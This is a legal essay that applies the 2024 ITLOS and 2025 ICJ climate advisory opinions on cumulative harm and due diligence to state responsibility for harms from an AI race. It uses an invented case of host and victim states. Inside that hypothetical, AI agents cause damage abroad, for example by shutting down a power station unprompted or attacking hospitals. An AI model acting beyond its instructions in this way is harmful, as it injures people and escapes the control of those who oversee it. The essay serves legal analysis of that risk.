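# Shared duties of states for cumulative harm: the 2024–2025 climate advisory opinions applied to the AI race

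## The two opinions and the law they applied

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2024 and 2025, each answering legal questions from a group of states. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which sits in Hamburg, issued *Request for an Advisory Opinion submitted by the Commission of Small Island States* in 2024. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which sits in The Hague and is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, issued *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* in 2025.

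Both opinions dealt with a kind of harm that lawyers find awkward. Almost every state contributes to it, private companies do much of the emitting, and nobody can trace the loss of a particular beach to a particular power station. Advanced AI may produce harm of a similar shape. A small number of firms, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models under the jurisdiction of their host states. In an AI race, firms or states cut precautions because they expect rivals to move first, and a country that hosts none of the firms may bear the loss. The climate opinions are probably the closest judicial guidance on whether that country would have a legal claim, against which states, and for how much, though how closely they fit AI is a separate question.

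### The two requests

On 31 October 2021, island states concluded an agreement that set up the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law and expressly empowered it to request advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Commission had six members when it used that power on 12 December 2022: Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu, Palau, Niue, Vanuatu and Saint Lucia. It asked what specific obligations states have under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution in relation to the effects of climate change, and to protect and preserve the marine environment from climate impacts. The tribunal answered on 21 May 2024. According to its press release, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), the judges agreed on every reply.

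Some participants had argued that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea might have to decline the request because states outside the Commission had never consented to it. The tribunal replied that the consent of other states is irrelevant, since an advisory opinion is given to the body that asked for it and has no binding force. Because the opinion would not be binding, six small countries could obtain one that covered the duties of all the Convention's parties.

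The second request began as a campaign by young people in the Pacific, and Vanuatu's government took it to the UN General Assembly. On 29 March 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 77/276 without a vote, with 132 member states as co-sponsors. The Assembly asked the court (a) what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and (b) what legal consequences follow for states whose acts and omissions have caused significant harm to it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) counted 91 written statements, a record for advisory proceedings, and oral statements from 96 states and 11 organisations at the hearings of December 2024. The court answered on 23 July 2025, also unanimously.

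### Binding force and authority

Neither opinion is binding. A judgment of the court in a dispute between two states binds those states, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains that the UN bodies that ask for an advisory opinion can choose whether to give effect to it.

A state breaks no rule merely by ignoring an advisory opinion. It may still break the rule that the opinion describes, because a treaty or custom binds the state to that rule independently of the opinion. The International Court of Justice described its task in these terms, repeating from its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that it "states the existing law and does not legislate". A lawyer who relies on the 2025 opinion is using it as very good evidence of what the law is.

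Kittichaisaree (2024), a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea who attached a declaration to its climate opinion, distinguished an opinion's authority from whether it is binding, and gave advisory findings no less weight than findings in judgments. That is one judge's view, but the courts act as though it were right. In 2025 the International Court of Justice based part of its account of the duty to prevent harm on its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. The tribunal took much of its language about due diligence from a 2011 advisory opinion by its Seabed Disputes Chamber. The court also cited the tribunal's 2024 opinion when it described the standard of care that states owe the climate as "stringent".

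One participant in the proceedings worried that the court would make law rather than state it. In reply, the court again drew on its 1996 opinion, acknowledging that a court stating the law sometimes has to specify its scope and note its general trend. This leaves room for a state that dislikes a finding to argue in a later case that the judges specified too much. That argument would be hard to make about climate because the court was unanimous. On AI, a government has an easier argument, since it can accept both opinions in full and reply that the judges were talking about greenhouse gases.

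### Treaty and custom

A treaty is an agreement that binds only the states that join it. Custom is unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed nothing. For example, a state outside the 2015 Paris Agreement is not obliged by it to file a national climate plan, but still has the customary duty to prevent significant harm. It must act with due diligence so that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not seriously harm the environment of other states or areas that all states share. The International Court of Justice confirmed in paragraph 409 of its opinion that this duty applies to states outside the climate treaties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the finding mattered in practice because the United States was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement.

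The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted one treaty, the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which then had 168 states and one international organisation as parties. Some participants also asked it to rule on states' obligations under the Paris Agreement, but it declined and used the climate treaties only to help interpret the Convention. Under the Convention, marine pollution occurs when humans directly or indirectly introduce a substance or energy into the marine environment and this has, or is likely to have, harmful effects. Greenhouse gases are substances and heat is a form of energy. The ocean absorbs carbon dioxide and stores the heat that the gases trap, and the resulting acidification and warming cause harm. The tribunal's central finding was therefore that the emissions are marine pollution and the Convention's duties apply to them. This argument depends on the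 wording of the Convention's definition, so it does not carry over to software. The tribunal's holding on the nature of a state's duty to regulate private firms is more general.

The International Court of Justice had a wider brief because question (a) referred to obligations "under international law" without qualification, which the court took to mean all of international law. It listed the most directly relevant law as the UN Charter, the three climate treaties, the Convention on the Law of the Sea, several other environmental treaties, human rights law and two rules of customary law. Those two rules are the duty to prevent significant environmental harm and the duty to co-operate in protecting the environment.

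Several states objected to this breadth, arguing that the climate treaties, as carefully negotiated compromises, had displaced all other rules under the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*). The court answered that the maxim applies only if there is an actual inconsistency between the rules or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other, and it found neither. The customary duty therefore exists independently of the treaties. This matters more for AI than most of what the court held about the treaties themselves, because where states have not agreed a treaty that sets the relevant duty, custom is the obvious place to look for one.

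### Duties, and what follows from breaking them

International lawyers separate primary rules, which impose duties, from secondary rules, which determine what happens after a breach. Suppose a state lets a chemical plant drain into a river that flows into a neighbouring state. A primary rule required it to use the means it reasonably had to stop the pollution. Secondary rules now require it to end the breach and pay its neighbour for the dead fish.

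In paragraph 148, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea limited its opinion to primary obligations. It based this on the wording of the request, which referred to "obligations" but never to "responsibility" or "liability", whereas the two earlier requests for advisory opinions, in proceedings that ended in 2011 and 2015, had explicitly included questions about liability. The Commission had explained that it was asking about duties, not compensation. The tribunal observed that a state incurs international responsibility if it fails to take the necessary measures, but it did not work out what that entails.

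Of the two opinions, the International Court of Justice's sets out the consequences of a breach, which were the subject of question (b). The court applied the general law of state responsibility, under which a state in breach must still perform its duty, must stop the wrongful conduct and, where the conditions are met, must make reparation through restitution, compensation or satisfaction (such as an acknowledgement or apology).

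Much of that general law comes from the articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission (ILC) completed in 2001. The General Assembly elects the ILC's members, who are legal experts, to codify international law and help develop it. Under the articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and the conduct breaches an obligation that bound the state at the time. The articles apply once a state has broken some other rule, and they impose no duties of their own about matters such as rivers or emissions.

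States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so their legal force depends on how far they match custom. The International Court of Justice has relied on them before and considers that they reflect custom "in many respects", which leaves room to contest a particular article. It also repeated, from a 2007 judgment on genocide, that the rules on responsibility do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on special ones. If that is right, a claimant in an AI dispute would need to show that the defendant had broken a duty, and the existing rules of responsibility would then apply, including those for injuries to which several states contributed.

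In the same year, the ILC also finished its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are easy to confuse with the first text. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant harm across a border. The state where the activity takes place has primary duties to take appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk, require prior authorisation, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. Like the first text, the prevention articles are not a treaty. They also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, which makes them hard to apply to training and running software.

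### Conduct, result and due diligence

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. The Paris Agreement contains both. Preparing and communicating a national climate plan is an obligation of result, so a party that has filed no plan is in breach even if its officials worked hard on one. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, so a party that misses its target is not in breach for that reason alone. The International Court of Justice warned against overstating the distinction, because some obligations have features of both and neither type is automatically more onerous.

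The duty to prevent significant harm is an obligation of conduct, judged by the standard of due diligence. Using a formula that goes back to its 2007 genocide judgment, the court said that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm so far as possible. They do not have to guarantee that none will occur.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea reasoned that to control private polluters, a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, together with enough vigilance to make them work. It considered it unreasonable to hold a diligent state responsible simply because pollution happened. For example, suppose oil terminals in two countries leak and cause identical damage across a border. One government had licensed its terminal, inspected it regularly and made the operator replace worn valves, while the other had the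 same statute but no inspectors. Only the second government has plainly fallen short. Both courts added that the standard of diligence is stringent for climate harm and higher for states with greater capabilities.

### What the judges left undecided

Neither court named a responsible state. The tribunal addressed only primary obligations, so the question did not arise. The International Court of Justice repeatedly declined to name one, because responsibility requires a case-by-case assessment of the facts and the Court was not prejudging any future claim. For the same reason, it did not set states' shares of responsibility. It called causation and the apportionment of responsibility for harm complex questions beyond the scope of the proceedings.

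The court also left open the date from which a state could be in breach. Under the ILC's responsibility articles, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it when the conduct took place, and the court accepted that the date may depend on when scientists understood the causes of climate change well enough. A claim about AI would face the same problem, with the science at an earlier and less settled stage.

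The court dealt only with unlawful conduct. Some participants wanted it to address damage from lawful acts too, but it read question (b) as not extending that far. It also held that the "polluter pays" principle was not part of the applicable law, though it allowed that strict liability (liability without fault) for hazardous acts may be developing. The opinion itself is the better source on this point, because the summary in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists "polluter pays" among the principles the court accepted. Under the law as the court set it out, a state that has suffered a loss has no claim without a breach, even if it can point to damage and a profitable foreign industry.

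As for AI, it was not before either court. Every question in both requests concerned greenhouse gas emissions and their effects.

### An invented case

The facts below are invented. They are simple enough to test each legal step against, and they correspond to no actual country or incident.

States A, B and C each host frontier developers, and the developers compete with one another.

- State A used to require testing before a firm could release a new model. It has repealed the rule.
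- State B has safety rules in force and does not enforce them.
- State C has few resources and no rules on the subject.
- State D hosts no frontier developer. It suffers a large loss.

In version 1, investigators trace the loss to a single AI system that a firm built in B. In version 2, the loss arises from the interaction of many firms' agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The firms work in all three host states. No agent would have done the damage alone, and no expert can divide it into shares. Both versions leave the kind of loss open because physical destruction and purely financial damage may fall under different rules.

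None of the host governments built or operated any of these systems, so any claim D has against them rests on what they did or failed to do as regulators. Version 1 gives D an obvious first defendant. In version 2, each of the three governments can argue that its own firms' contribution would have been harmless without the others', so D's legal adviser must first ask whether a state can owe a duty over a contribution that is harmless on its own.

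## When many contributions together create a duty

The judges in both climate opinions accepted that a state can owe a duty over a contribution that would do no harm on its own. The International Court of Justice explained why in paragraphs 274 to 279, where it applied the customary duty to prevent significant harm to greenhouse gas emissions. For part of that reasoning, the Court reused passages that ITLOS (2024) had written on other points, and all of it depends on scientific findings that the participating states accepted. Both facts matter to a lawyer who wants to apply the reasoning to another kind of harm.

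### A rule from disputes between neighbours

The duty goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in the United States. In their 1941 award, the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause such injury in another's, if the case is of serious consequence and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In 1949, in the *Corfu Channel* case between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court of Justice stated the principle more broadly, holding that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. The court gave the duty its modern wording in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, about a river between Argentina and Uruguay, which says that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory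 that cause significant damage to another state's environment.

Each of these cases had one source state and one complainant. In the climate proceedings, some states argued that the rule covered only direct cross-border harm, and that climate change was different because it is cumulative and global. The court rejected this argument in paragraph 134. It relied on its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, in which it had said that states must respect the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". No state owns the high seas, so a rule that protects them cannot be limited to harm to neighbouring states.

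That dealt with the global part of the objection but not the cumulative part, since a single state could pollute the high seas by itself. The court addressed accumulation later in the opinion, starting with risk.

### From risk to duty

Under paragraph 274, the duty to prevent arises when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. The court called such a risk "necessary to trigger application of the duty" in its headnotes, printed in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The duty binds a state before any harm occurs, and it continues afterward if there is a risk of more. Whether a risk is significant depends on the setting, so a discharge that an open coast would dilute may seriously harm a small wetland.

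Under paragraph 274, a government must act once the risk exists, even if no one has been hurt. This goes further than *Trail Smelter*, where the arbitrators required an injury and good evidence of it.

Paragraph 275 defines risk by both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. A dam with a small chance of flooding a town may pose a significant risk, and so may a pipe that is almost certain to leak a moderate amount of oil. The court gave no formula for combining the two factors and no number at which a risk becomes significant. It required states to take into account the risks that current activities might pose in the future, including in the long term.

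Both parts of this definition come from paragraphs 239 and 397 of the ITLOS opinion, where the tribunal was explaining that due diligence requires more care for riskier activities. It had already used the Convention's definition of pollution to establish that the duties applied. The International Court of Justice used the same words to decide whether a duty arises at all, and then used risk again to set the level of care. I would not call this a mistake, because a standard that rises with risk must begin to apply at some level of risk.

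 Neither court, though, said how much risk is enough to start it.

Under paragraph 276, a risk of significant harm may exist where the harm comes from the cumulative effect of acts by various states and by private actors under their jurisdiction or control, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share of responsibility. States must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of their own acts and of the activities planned under their jurisdiction.

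Suppose ten states share a lake that can absorb 100 tonnes of a chemical a year before the fish die. Each state's factories discharge 15 tonnes, so the lake receives 150. No state's discharge would kill the fish on its own, and if one state stopped, the lake would still receive 135 tonnes and the fish would still die. Each government can therefore truthfully say that its own factories made no difference. Under paragraph 276 this is not a defence, because the duty arises from the risk posed by all 150 tonnes.

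For this step the court again cited ITLOS, this time a passage about environmental impact assessments. Article 206 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to assess planned activities that may cause substantial pollution. At paragraph 365, the tribunal observed that the article's wording does not preclude an assessment from covering cumulative impacts, since an activity may be insignificant in isolation but have significant effects in interaction with others. Two paragraphs later it went further and concluded that planned activities which may cause substantial marine pollution through emissions, including cumulative effects, must undergo an assessment. The court used this passage about a duty to assess harm to support a statement about a duty to prevent it. A state could object to that step, but it would then have to explain why the law requires governments to study combined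 effects that they are free to ignore.

In paragraph 277 the court applied this to the climate. The risk comes from the sum of all emitting activities over time rather than any specific one, but an individual activity can engage the duty even if it is environmentally insignificant by itself. The court added that states need to avert the risk through a co-ordinated and co-operative response because it results from what many of them do in combination.

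ITLOS's earlier opinion weighs against reading that last point as permission to wait for other states. The tribunal considered a similar argument, that only joint action could control greenhouse gases. It agreed that joint action was important but held that a state does not meet its obligation solely by taking part in global efforts, and must also take individual measures as appropriate.

Foster (2025) explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that governments must assess individual activities that are particularly significant. They may also reasonably assess the risks of emissions through general procedures that cover many forms of activity. The court did not require a separate legal assessment for every car journey, which would be absurd.

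The court concluded in paragraph 279 that the duty applies even though the conduct is diffuse. The duty arises from the general risk, to which states contribute "in markedly different ways". The court set no minimum contribution, so even a tiny emitter owes the duty, though how much a state emits affects how much diligence it must exercise.

If factory emissions had caused state D's loss in version 2 of the invented case, the first argument made by the governments of A, B and C would fail. Each would have owed a duty to regulate its own firms' emissions, even if it could prove that those emissions were harmless on their own. D could show that the duty existed without dividing the loss into shares.

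### Whether the duty applies and whether damage can be proved

Article 194(2) of the Convention closely resembles the customary duty. It obliges a state to do what is necessary to prevent pollution damage to other countries, whether the polluter is a public body or a private firm. Some participants told ITLOS that the article could not sensibly apply to greenhouse gases, because one state's emissions add to the amount in the atmosphere for decades and no government can keep them out of other states' territory.

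The tribunal conceded much of the factual point in paragraph 252, accepting that it would be difficult to specify how one state's emissions damage another because the causes of climate change are diffuse and cumulative and its effects are global. But it treated this as a difficulty about causation, separate from whether the obligation applies. Emissions are pollution under the Convention, and the tribunal found "no convincing reason" to exclude them from Article 194(2).

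A government that sets no limits on discharges into the lake has failed in its duty even if no one can trace the dead fish to its factories. A fishing state that wants compensation must prove more, and the tribunal's distinction only postpones that problem.

Some participants also argued, as a fallback, that Article 194(2) required nothing beyond the general duty in Article 194(1) to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. The tribunal rejected this too, because it would have left Article 194(2) with no effect on emissions. It added that the standard of diligence can be even more stringent for transboundary pollution, which it held to include the diffuse emissions that some states had wanted to exclude.

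### The objection that the court stretched the rule

The states that wanted to confine the customary duty to neighbours lost, but they had a better case than paragraph 134 suggests. In its judgments, the court had applied the duty only in disputes about transboundary impacts. The 1996 passage was a single sentence in an advisory opinion about weapons. Custom is supposed to come from what states do and believe, but to extend the duty from single sources to accumulated ones, the court cited another tribunal's reading of a treaty article on impact assessment. Controlling one plant could solve the problem in *Trail Smelter*, whereas no single defendant's restraint would protect a complainant from climate change.

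Brunnée's reading of the customary rule in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* addresses much of this. On her reading, the rule is about preventing harm, so a state breaches it by failing to take measures commensurate with the risk, even if it has not caused harm. If she is right, the rule was never limited to situations like those in the old disputes. Having one source and one victim made the harm easier to prove, but the duty had already arisen when the risk did.

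Brunnée acknowledges that in *Pulp Mills*, and more clearly in the 2015 cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court seemed to suggest that a state that skipped preventive steps broke the rule only if harm followed. She thinks the 2025 opinion resolves this, because the court said there that a failure to protect the climate system may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". She had already defended this reading in lectures published in 2020. Foster also describes the duty as arising from the general risk, but she explains the court's reasoning more than she defends it against the objection based on those earlier judgments.

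The risk-based reading answers the complaint about neighbours well. It helps less with the complaint about method, since a rule can be coherent without states having accepted it. The participants generally agreed that the duty exists, and most said it applies to climate change. Their statements to the court are better evidence of acceptance, but a claimant alleging a new kind of harm would have to find similar evidence elsewhere.

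### What the IPCC settled

Both courts took the facts about warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), so neither had to decide whether emissions warm the planet. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. Its reports are unusually useful in court because governments endorse them. Government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and they accept the longer underlying report as a balanced account without reviewing every line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it before a judge. No participant challenged the reports' authority before ITLOS, and participants before the International Court of Justice agreed that the reports were the best available science.

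The IPCC had found that human activities "unequivocally" caused global warming, with surface temperatures in 2011–2020 about 1.1°C above those of 1850–1900. It had also found that contributions were very unequal, with developed countries accounting for 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least-developed countries for 0.4%. The risks and losses escalate with every increment of warming, a finding to which the IPCC had given the highest of its five levels of confidence.

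The finding that each additional amount of warming makes matters worse makes the court's reasoning easier to accept. Each state's emissions add to the risk and each cut reduces it, so it is natural to call every state a contributor. On the lake, one state's restraint changed nothing because the total stayed above the level that kills fish. The wording of paragraph 276 seems wide enough to cover the lake as well, but the court did not have to decide such a case.

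The judges relied on the science only up to a point. The International Court of Justice held that whether a specific harm to a state is an effect of climate change must be assessed case by case. At ITLOS, some participants wanted the findings about 1.5°C of warming to set the minimum that states must do, while others objected that this would turn scientific information into a legal obligation. The tribunal said that science plays a crucial role in deciding which measures are necessary but cannot settle the matter alone.

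### The premises of the reasoning

The court's argument relies on three factual premises:

- There is a shared object that the contributions harm. Here it is the climate system, meaning the atmosphere, the waters, the living world and the solid earth, together with their interactions.
- All states contribute to the risk, through their own acts or through activities under their jurisdiction or control.
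- Science has established that the contributions together cause significant harm.

A claimant probably wouldn't need to show that all states contributed. The court mentioned contributions from all states to explain how climate change differs from ordinary transboundary harm, and why it could identify a general standard of conduct for all states. Its sentence on cumulative effects in paragraph 276 refers only to "various States" and private actors. Three host states might therefore be enough, just as ten were enough on the lake.

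The shared object is harder to leave out. If ten states pollute ten separate lakes, none of them has a combined effect to assess. The object must also be part of the environment for the claim to fall within the rule the court applied, and it is not obvious that the harm from AI would meet that condition.

Both courts left room for evidence of a combined effect that falls short of certainty. ITLOS held that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards the risks of activities under its jurisdiction, even where the evidence of their probability and severity is insufficient. Brunnée notes that the International Court of Justice likewise endorsed a passage under which states may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". But these statements concern how carefully a state must act once a duty applies. Neither court had to decide how much evidence of a combined effect is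 needed to create the duty, because the IPCC's evidence on climate change was uncontested.

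## Whether the duty reaches AI development

The duty that the judges applied to emissions protects the environment, whatever tool causes the damage. If an AI agent opened the valves of a chemical plant and poisoned a river that flows into another country, that country could rely on the duty more or less as it stands. But most of the losses that people fear from advanced AI, such as deaths, crippled power grids and emptied bank accounts, have little to do with the environment. For these, an injured state needs a rule that does not depend on damage to nature.

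D's legal adviser could rely on the general duty of states not to let anyone use their territory against other states, the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, or the human right to life. All three can apply to private firms indirectly, through the government that regulates them. Each has a different weakness, so which one is worth pleading depends largely on the kind of loss D has suffered.

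### Harmful use of territory

Under *Corfu Channel*, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This principle does not mention the environment, so a claimant can present the environmental duty as one application of a wider rule and argue that the rule also applies to AI.

The words "knowingly" and "rights" in the principle cause difficulty. A government that lets a firm train a model which might misbehave next year does not yet know of any act against anyone. D would also have to name the right that the act infringed. If foreign agents broke into the computers of D's health ministry, D could point to its sovereignty over its territory. If they all sold D's government bonds on the same morning, D might be much poorer, but it is hard to say which right they had infringed.

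Governments have already argued about how far this duty extends to hacking. Hackers, like AI developers, are often private actors, and the damage they do is rarely environmental. If the duty covers a government that tolerates hackers, a claimant could cite that as a loose precedent for applying it to AI.

### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online. *Due diligence*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects their official positions. France described it in 2019 as a customary obligation. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the African Union also treat it as binding. Israel said in 2020 that it was not a binding rule in the cyber context, and New Zealand was "not yet convinced". In 2021 the United Kingdom found too little state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States said that it had not identified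 the practice and legal conviction to support one.

The sceptics rely heavily on a 2015 report by a group of governmental experts at the United Nations, which included much the same idea in a list of voluntary norms. That would be odd if it were already a legal duty. Canada, which was still studying the question in 2022, replied that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one. That seems right, but anyone who claims that a binding duty exists must still show that states behave as if the law required them to act.

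Scholars divide along similar lines. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that due diligence obligations belong to specific primary rules and that due diligence alone cannot create duties for every area of activity. Coco and Dias (2021) answer this kind of scepticism by arguing that a patchwork of protective obligations already applies in cyberspace by default, whether or not states agree on a single cyber duty. On Kenny's view, D must first find a primary rule that covers AI, while Coco and Dias would let it build a case from existing duties.

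Counting states on each side would understate D's problem. In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice said that the practice behind a customary rule should include the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. For a rule about frontier developers, those are the states that host the developers, and the United States, home of OpenAI and Google, is among the doubters. It accepts that a state which receives notice of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity", but does not say that this duty comes from custom. China, the other main host, said in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to serve digital activities that undermine national security or interests. The word "shall" implies an obligation, but China did not say where the obligation comes from.

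Israel made the objection that bears most directly on the climate opinions. It warned against borrowing from environmental law because a state typically controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is "mostly private and decentralized". This argument is persuasive for hacking but weaker for the training of frontier models, which a small number of known firms carry out in very large data centres. A government can inspect those firms but not every laptop. This difference may not last. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that AI is code, that anyone with enough computing power can run it, and that the barriers to entry are falling fast. Once copies of a dangerous model are on private machines in many countries, Israel's description fits AI quite well.

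Even the states that accept the duty online often mean something narrower than prevention. CCDCOE treats it as a duty of conduct towards harmful operations that entails no duty of prevention. Norway sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations, but asks a state to take reasonably available measures to end one that it knows or should have known about. Ireland goes further and finds a preventive element where a state is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to do something harmful. If a binding duty existed, New Zealand would want it to apply only where the state had actual knowledge.

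On the narrower view, the duty would begin only when a state learned, or should have learned, of a harmful operation in progress, so state A could repeal its testing rule without breaching it. State B would be more likely to be in breach if D had told B's officials that an agent running in B was attacking D's hospitals, and they had done nothing. A duty to shut down a known attacker is valuable, but it is much weaker than the duty to regulate in advance that the courts found for emissions.

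### Harm through physical consequences

The International Law Commission (2001) wrote its prevention articles about hazardous activities in general, so D would not have to show damage to the environment. In Article 2, the Commission defined harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment" and defined risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from AI.

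The obstacle is that Article 1 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) covers only harm caused through "physical consequences". According to the commentary, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law" rather than from an intervening policy decision. The Commission gave the example that stockpiling weapons does not have the consequence that they will be used in a war, because a government would have to decide to use them. But a stockpile does carry an inherent risk that the weapons will explode in the warehouse.

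The articles would not cover a model that a foreign army uses to plan an attack, because it resembles the weapons used in war. An agent that shuts down a power station in D without being told to is a harder case. D's lawyers would compare this with the explosion in the warehouse, since no government made a decision between the activity and the damage. The host state would answer that explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, while a model is dangerous because of what it computes, and that a blackout in D does not follow by any law of nature from running a data centre in B. D has the better argument on the intervening decision, but the host state probably has the better one on the physical quality of the activity, at least under the commentary as the Commission wrote it.

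A purely financial loss is even harder to bring under the duty. The Commission agreed to exclude harm from states' monetary and socio-economic policies. That exclusion does not strictly apply to private trading agents, since they are not state policy, but a crash in bond prices still lacks the physical link the commentary requires.

D can try to rely on custom instead of the articles. The Commission said it set the physical limit to bring the topic "within a manageable scope", which is a reason to write a shorter text but little evidence of where custom stops. The articles have modest authority anyway. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls that the General Assembly took note of the articles.

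Some states already read custom more widely. Costa Rica stated in 2023 that the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm covers non-physical harm to people and property, such as harm from online disinformation campaigns. The Czech Republic said in 2024 that the harm that triggers due diligence in cyberspace need not be physical and could include interference with critical infrastructure. The Netherlands had said something similar in 2019. These statements are useful to D, but they come from position papers about cyber operations, in which the typical wrongdoer intends the harm. A state could consistently accept that the duty covers non-physical harm from such operations and deny that it covers harm from a developer's product that goes wrong.

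### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues start from human rights, which lets them avoid the question of physical consequences. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, to the World Trade Organization's food safety agreement, and to European Union courts that have applied it to public health.

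Their footnotes cite substantial authority against their view. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel observed in 2006 that its status in general international law was still debated. Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The 2025 climate opinion does not settle the matter, because the International Court of Justice called precaution an integral part of due diligence while explaining the environmental duty.

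The right to life gives more support for extending the duty to AI development. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2019 that under the treaty's right to life, states must respond with due diligence to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no one dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities, such as a waste site near homes. States owe these duties whether the operator is public or private, which matters for AI because firms have no direct obligations under human rights law as it stands.

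Druzin and colleagues also see a practical advantage in human rights treaties, which have committees and courts that already have jurisdiction over complaints. A claimant relying on precaution outside human rights law might struggle to find a tribunal.

The duty depends partly on how imminent the threat is. In a 1998 case about a failure of policing, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. Druzin and colleagues consider that test too restrictive for dangers to society at large, and they can cite decisions that relax it. But those decisions concerned dangerous sites with known locations and neighbours. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. The committee nevertheless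 found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A host state would likewise argue that it still had time to protect people from AI.

D's people also live outside the host states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for damage to people abroad if the activity originated in its territory, and D needs that rule. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to apply such a rule to climate change, when young Portuguese applicants tried to bring a case against dozens of other European states over their emissions. A claimant would therefore have a much better chance before the Inter-American Court than before the European Court, but the states that host frontier developers have not all accepted the same courts.

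Finally, the right to life is probably D's strongest available argument if the failure of a hospital network killed patients there, but it doesn't help if D lost only money. None of the existing rules fits a purely financial loss well, and D's adviser should tell the government this before it spends much on litigation.

### Plausible indications of risk

Even if D finds a broad enough rule, it must still show that there was a risk for the host states to regulate, and the climate opinions only partly help it do so. The International Court of Justice made the strictness of due diligence depend on the evidence. It demands more of every state where generally recognised scientific evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. Where there is reliable evidence of a risk, states must take appropriate measures. A state also may not disregard "plausible indications" of risk, a weaker level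 of evidence described in the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining.

Much of the evidence that Druzin and colleagues offer is expert opinion. In a 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, called for decisive action to avoid catastrophic outcomes. Druzin himself signed a similar statement. Politicians have also voiced concern. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At the AI Safety Summit that year, China's representative, Wu, described AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable".

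A survey is limited evidence here because it records what researchers believe about systems that did not exist when they answered. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of consensus. They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers that scientists accept as possible but cannot put a likelihood on, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the third group. Industry groups have used the same uncertainty to argue against regulation. In 2024, the Chamber of Progress complained that a Californian AI safety bill would force developers to "engage in speculative fiction".

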